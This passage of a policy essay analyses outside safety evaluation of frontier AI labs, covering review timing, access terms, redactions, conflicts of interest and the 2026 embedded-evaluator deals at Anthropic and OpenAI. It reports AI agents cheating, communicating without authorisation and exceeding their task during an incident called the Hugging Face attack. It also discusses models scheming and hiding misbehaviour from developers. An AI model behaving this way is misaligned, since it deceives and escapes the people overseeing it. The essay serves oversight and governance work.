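The investigation therefore describes what the agents did in fair detail, but OpenAI can't learn from it how to train the next model differently. An evaluator who was present during training would have been better placed to study that. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a run that contributed to the main model. But by then its staff had used what they learned from the attack to improve the monitoring software, so an outsider with the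 May version might have missed the trend.

### Four points of entry

| When outsiders come in | What they can examine | What the lab can still change | What a delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The plan, sandboxes, training tasks and earlier models | Almost anything, including whether to train the model | Idle computers and later models; little if the review fits into planning |
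| During training | Checkpoints, training data and agents' transcripts | Rewards, data and monitoring; it can go back to an earlier checkpoint | Little if training continues during the review |
| Before internal deployment | A nearly finished model, with its monitoring and permissions | Further training, what staff use the model for and what its agents can reach | Slower research; lost sales only if the launch slips |
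| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | Safeguards, who gets access and the launch date | Revenue and lead over rivals, while internal use continues |

A review that causes no delay can be worthwhile even if it finds much less. In the earlier example, a three-week review before release was worth $38.05m and its delay cost $30m, a net gain of $8.05m. A review during training that was worth a quarter as much but caused no delay would gain about $9.5m before staff costs.

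Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives another reason to examine a model during training. Apollo is worried about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A finished model can get away with scheming only if it judges well when to misbehave and people can't follow its reasoning. Earlier in training, it may be more careless or easier to understand, and further training may hide the evidence.

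The Hugging Face attack doesn't support this second argument, because the agents wrote openly in their chains of thought that they were exceeding their task. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also admits nobody has yet seen a real case of the kind it fears, so nobody knows exactly how to test for one.

Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and rewards, and review a log of what staff did when something went wrong. The log would be useful because developers often respond to bad behaviour by training it away. Each fix may be sensible, but after many fixes the lab may have selected a model whose bad behaviour is merely harder to see. Outsiders who receive only the finished model can't find out how many fixes the lab made.

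Outsiders can't test the final safeguards until they exist, so a lab still needs some review before release to look for jailbreaks. For misalignment, a review before internal deployment seems better, because the reviewers get nearly the same model and the lab hasn't yet used it on its own code and research.

A lab can also have outsiders test at several points instead of choosing a single date in advance. AISI suggests testing whenever the risk is likely to have risen, for example when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, or after release when the lab connects the model to new tools.

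### What early lessons are worth

Early advice can be out of date by the time the lab needs it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* analyses this problem for safety research. In its model, research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S, which multiplies the monthly risk of catastrophe by e^(−S). Raising S by about 0.69 halves the risk.

Knowledge gained early makes every later model safer, including those that a later pause would come too late to protect. But research done later may be more productive, and its findings have less time to lose their value as models change. The paper proves a rule for weighing these effects when pauses are equally long and devote the same share of computing to safety, and notes that a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the risk limit.

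The paper's numerical scenario shows why much of the learning can't wait for the final model. Without protection, that model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. Even if the lab devoted all its computing to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The scenario relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 17-month estimate is very uncertain.

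The paper doesn't model outside review, but the same trade-off applies when a reviewer's lesson carries over from one model to the next. Suppose a model spends six months in training, two in internal use and twelve on public sale, and every month is equally dangerous. A lesson learned before training could reduce the risk for 20 months, while one learned before internal deployment could do so for 14. The early lesson is more valuable only if it keeps more than 70% of its effect on average. If the training months were especially dangerous, it could keep less than 70% and still be more valuable.

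Some advice stays useful for longer than other advice. OpenAI's repairs to Artifactory on 5 and 6 July kept the agents off the internet for about two days, while a rule about who can stop a run, and when, could have remained useful for years. A lab should therefore ask outsiders about its sandboxes and emergency procedures before training, and leave detailed tests of behaviour until it has a model close to the one it will use.

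### Reviewers who stay

Evaluators who work inside the lab all year can do both. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous review, in which embedded evaluators watch for changes, check whether fixes still work and investigate serious incidents. Until labs can arrange this, they suggest periodic visits of flexible length. Embedded evaluators would already know the systems when a new model was ready, so the lab would need to delay a launch only if they found something serious.

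Apollo similarly expects that reviews during training won't slow releases, because they can run alongside the work. That may be optimistic, since any review takes up staff time, and Apollo says that staff who work on alignment during a model's development are already rushed. In six days, the METR and Redwood investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, at an unusually busy time for the company. Apollo also doubts that free help with debugging would make up for the burden of a review, because a lab's staff already look for the faults that make a product worse.

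Computing can be expensive too. The investigators used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days. At that rate, a working year of 250 days would cost almost $17m, although most weeks wouldn't involve an incident on that scale and the credits cost OpenAI less than their listed price. Even $17m is less than the cost of two weeks' delay in the cheaper version of the earlier example.

Secrecy is probably the harder problem. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone can pass on in a sentence, such as a detail of a training method. A lab can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. But an evaluator can't forget a training method, so the lab has to rely mainly on a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues add that people on site may come across secrets unrelated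 to their work. They suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them physically away from unrelated projects, and making them wait before taking certain other jobs.

A lab that isn't ready to show outsiders its current training run could start with an old one, whose secrets are worth less to a rival, or with the data from a short stretch between two checkpoints. Apollo suggests both as pilots. A review of an old run would come too late to protect anyone from that model, but evaluators would learn from it how to examine the next one.

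## On what terms can an outside judgement be trusted?

An evaluator who works inside a lab can see much more than one who tests a finished model through an API. But the lab still chooses the evaluator, decides what to show them and may edit the report. A favourable report might therefore mean that the model is safe, or only that the lab picked someone unlikely to find problems.

A hypothetical example shows how much the terms matter. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and a good reviewer finds it half the time and never raises a false alarm. After a favourable report, the chance of a flaw drops from 20% to about 11%. If the lab picks a lenient reviewer who finds only one flaw in ten, a favourable report lowers the chance to about 18%. If the lab can edit the report and removes any mention of a flaw, every report is favourable and the chance stays at 20%.

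A right to block publication, by contrast, doesn't change what a favourable report means, but it keeps unfavourable ones from the public. If the lab had announced the review in advance, people would notice that no report had appeared, and in this example they could be sure that the reviewer had found a flaw. A lab that wants people to believe its reviews should therefore announce them before anyone knows the results.

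### What the old contracts allowed

METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions of GPT-4. The testers said that to make a reliable judgement they would need to test the final version and do some fine-tuning themselves. Some people nevertheless believed that METR officially oversaw the leading labs and would warn the public about anything alarming. METR had to explain that it had only run informal pilots, under confidentiality agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

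In 2024 critics complained that the labs hardly used outside evaluators. Anthropic had said working with METR took a lot of scientific and engineering support. The critics answered that this might explain why labs were slow to give deep access, but not why they withheld ordinary API access before a release. An Anthropic employee later argued that no outside organisation could yet carry out a strong audit. METR thought the labs' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity or expertise.

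Even an evaluator with access might not be free to describe what it found. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with evaluators. The evaluators had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and anything they discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. In one extract, the terms of the contract were also confidential, so the evaluator would have needed permission to tell readers about the approval requirement.

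OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It may well have used its approval power only for those purposes, but the extracts it published don't limit the power to them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the extracts, because they let readers see how much control it had over reports such as METR's on GPT-5.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the labs and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what its rivals did. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this and spoke of "employee-like access".

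That phrase is vague, because a lab's employees don't all have the same access. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with a stricter definition. They wanted evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to speak candidly and one-to-one with staff.

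The negotiations that followed were difficult. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. It also reported, in a story NDTV syndicated as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that Anthropic had recently become more open.

### What Anthropic agreed to

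Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

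Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. This could be the most useful term, because an outsider often doesn't know what to ask for until an employee mentions it.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Readers of a favourable review therefore need to know which tier the reviewer was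 in.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

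### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each organisation has a different task and different terms.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest stay, in which a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. The team will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

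Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models are aligned. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

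Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. This looks a lot like contract work, according to the newsletter thezvi, which also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn. The work could still make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent assessment.

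| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI; it must know before substantive talks with others | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
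| Publication | No veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices | Two reports; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
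| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, with a longer visit planned for early 2027 |
| Money | METR took no payment for its previous assessment | Apollo generally asks for a market rate | No payment; OpenAI covers computing |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. Outsiders otherwise know least about these models, and Transluce will have access to at least one. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models and badly on an unreleased one, it can tell the public only about the released ones. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so people with the power to delay a release should see the rest.

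### Does this keep Altman's promise?

Many safety researchers say OpenAI's new safety program doesn't give outside evaluators enough access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluating organisations seem able to talk to employees, and only to approved ones. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She wants evaluators to interview employees because "they tell you what you're missing".

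Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and has given each evaluator different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. The newsletter thezvi welcomes the four projects as a start but points out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

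Some of the sharpest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. They had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they argue that the new terms make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left he watched evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, when Altman had already promised it. According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason for firing the three was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Former employees may have grievances, and the public can't judge whether the firings were fair. But current staff know about the firings and may now be afraid to tell an evaluator anything that hasn't been cleared.

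OpenAI says there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the evaluators are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

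The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, because Anthropic, which had similar secrets to protect, had agreed to much wider access a month earlier.

OpenAI has done better than Anthropic in one respect, because it is bringing in several organisations with different methods, as the letter recommends, while Anthropic gives its fullest access to METR alone. OpenAI's agreements also cover training and internal use. If the 2027 visits come with wider access, these pilots will look like a reasonable first step. However, OpenAI's announcement tied the pilots to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

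### Why labs want limits

A lab has good reasons to withhold some information from outsiders, or at least to stop them from publishing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Attackers could also steal information that a lab shares with an evaluator. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

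Lawsuits are another reason for caution. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator's account of such an incident could become evidence against the company, so its lawyers have a reason to limit what outsiders see and write down, even if its safety staff would like to show them more.

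The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so no list of permitted redactions will separate the two. For example, if a lab has found a way to make its models do most of its research, the method is very valuable to a rival, and it is also what the public most needs to know about.

### A report with most of the evidence missing

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models. Anthropic says the project was separate from the embedded evaluators it promised in September.

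In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

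Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in comments printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the acceleration would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster" and so increase the risk that METR is worried about. The argument is serious, but a lab could use it to justify removing almost anything important. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

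There are still reasons to take that judgement seriously. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The result also seems to have surprised METR's researchers, who hadn't expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A reviewer's finding is more believable when it goes against what they expected.

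METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report, went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" mark in its scaling policy. If she is right, Anthropic has met one of its two conditions for a mandatory external review.

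A more honest reviewer wouldn't remove the remaining doubts, which are about the evidence. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so readers can't tell how strong it is.

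A second evaluator could reduce this problem without revealing secrets to rivals. If another organisation saw the same unredacted evidence and wrote its conclusions before reading METR's, the public would at least know whether two independent readers agreed. The letter's signatories want labs to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This would take some of the lab's staff time and increase the risk of a leak, but much less than publication would.

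### Money and other kinds of dependence

The letter proposes that a lab shouldn't own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Apollo Research has similar rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, and it refuses grants or investments from companies it evaluates. But it generally wants those companies to pay a fair market price for its work, because it thinks a healthy evaluation industry needs proper funding.

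METR and Transluce took no payment for the work described here. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR only free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Few organisations could afford to do such work unpaid. METR can because it raised commitments of about $71m in six months.

Refusing payment probably makes an evaluator more credible, but it removes only part of the conflict of interest. An unpaid evaluator has no next contract to lose, but it can still worry about losing access, which donors can't replace. A lab that disliked METR's conclusions could invite someone else next time. The letter therefore also calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It would also help if the lab granted access for a fixed term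 of several years and couldn't end it early because of a finding.

Evaluators have little bargaining power. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity in September, but two months later Transluce accepted terms much weaker than those in the letter. Accepting them was probably sensible, since evaluators learn more from limited access than from none, and Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. But an evaluator can only accept or decline a lab's offer, so stronger terms will probably have to come from law or from several evaluators refusing the same conditions.

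### When a review makes things worse

Outside review can also do harm by reassuring people too much. AI companies have presented external evaluators as a way to keep advancing safely without slowing down, and a regulator or customer who hears that outsiders have examined a model may stop asking questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would release an unreviewed model only to a small group. The model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and a weak review would have a 10% chance of finding it. A favourable result lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 4.5%. If the lab therefore releases the model to ten times as many people, the expected harm is about nine times as large as without the review.

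The lab's own staff may also become less careful if they know that someone else will check. If they catch 90% of serious flaws and outsiders catch 40% of the rest, 6% get through. But if the staff catch only 80% because they expect the outside check, 12% get through, which is more than the 10% that got through without outsiders.

METR's November report alarmed many readers, and NPR reports that some of them called for new regulation. The risk of false reassurance is greatest when a narrow review finds no problems and the company describes it as a general endorsement. Evaluators can make such a claim harder by stating at the top of a report what they didn't examine and which decisions the report can't support. Apollo's agreement allows it to do this, and it plans to list the questions it couldn't assess. Under the old contracts, OpenAI could have refused to approve such a list.

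### Making sure somebody answers

A lab may do nothing about an evaluator's findings even if the evaluator has excellent access and full freedom to publish. An outsider's warning could get lost as easily as the early signs of the Hugging Face attack did, for instance if it goes to whichever employee arranged the visit.

The agreement should name one person who must answer each serious finding by a fixed date. That person needs the authority to delay a release or stop a training run, or at least direct access to someone who has it. At Anthropic, the obvious choice is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who already shares the final decision on deployment with the chief executive. At OpenAI, Transluce takes disputes about access and redactions to a point of contact, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

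The committee is worth reaching because it has used its power. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified at a trial involving Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company hadn't resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, finds this encouraging but notes that outsiders know little about when or why the committee stepped in, and doubts that the committee's oversight is as independent as it should be, partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

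An evaluator is more likely to persuade the committee if its members hear the findings directly instead of reading an executive's summary. The letter asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards for this reason. Direct communication matters most just before a launch, when executives have the strongest motive to describe a finding as minor.

The lab should also publish its reply. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. McCandlish has promised a report on how fast Anthropic is progressing and where it stands against its scaling policy, which would let readers compare Anthropic's answer with METR's. In a useful reply, the lab would say what it will change, who is responsible and by when, or why it disagrees. If it has to publish the reply before the release, it can't delay to see whether people lose interest. The next evaluator can then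 begin by checking which promises the lab kept.
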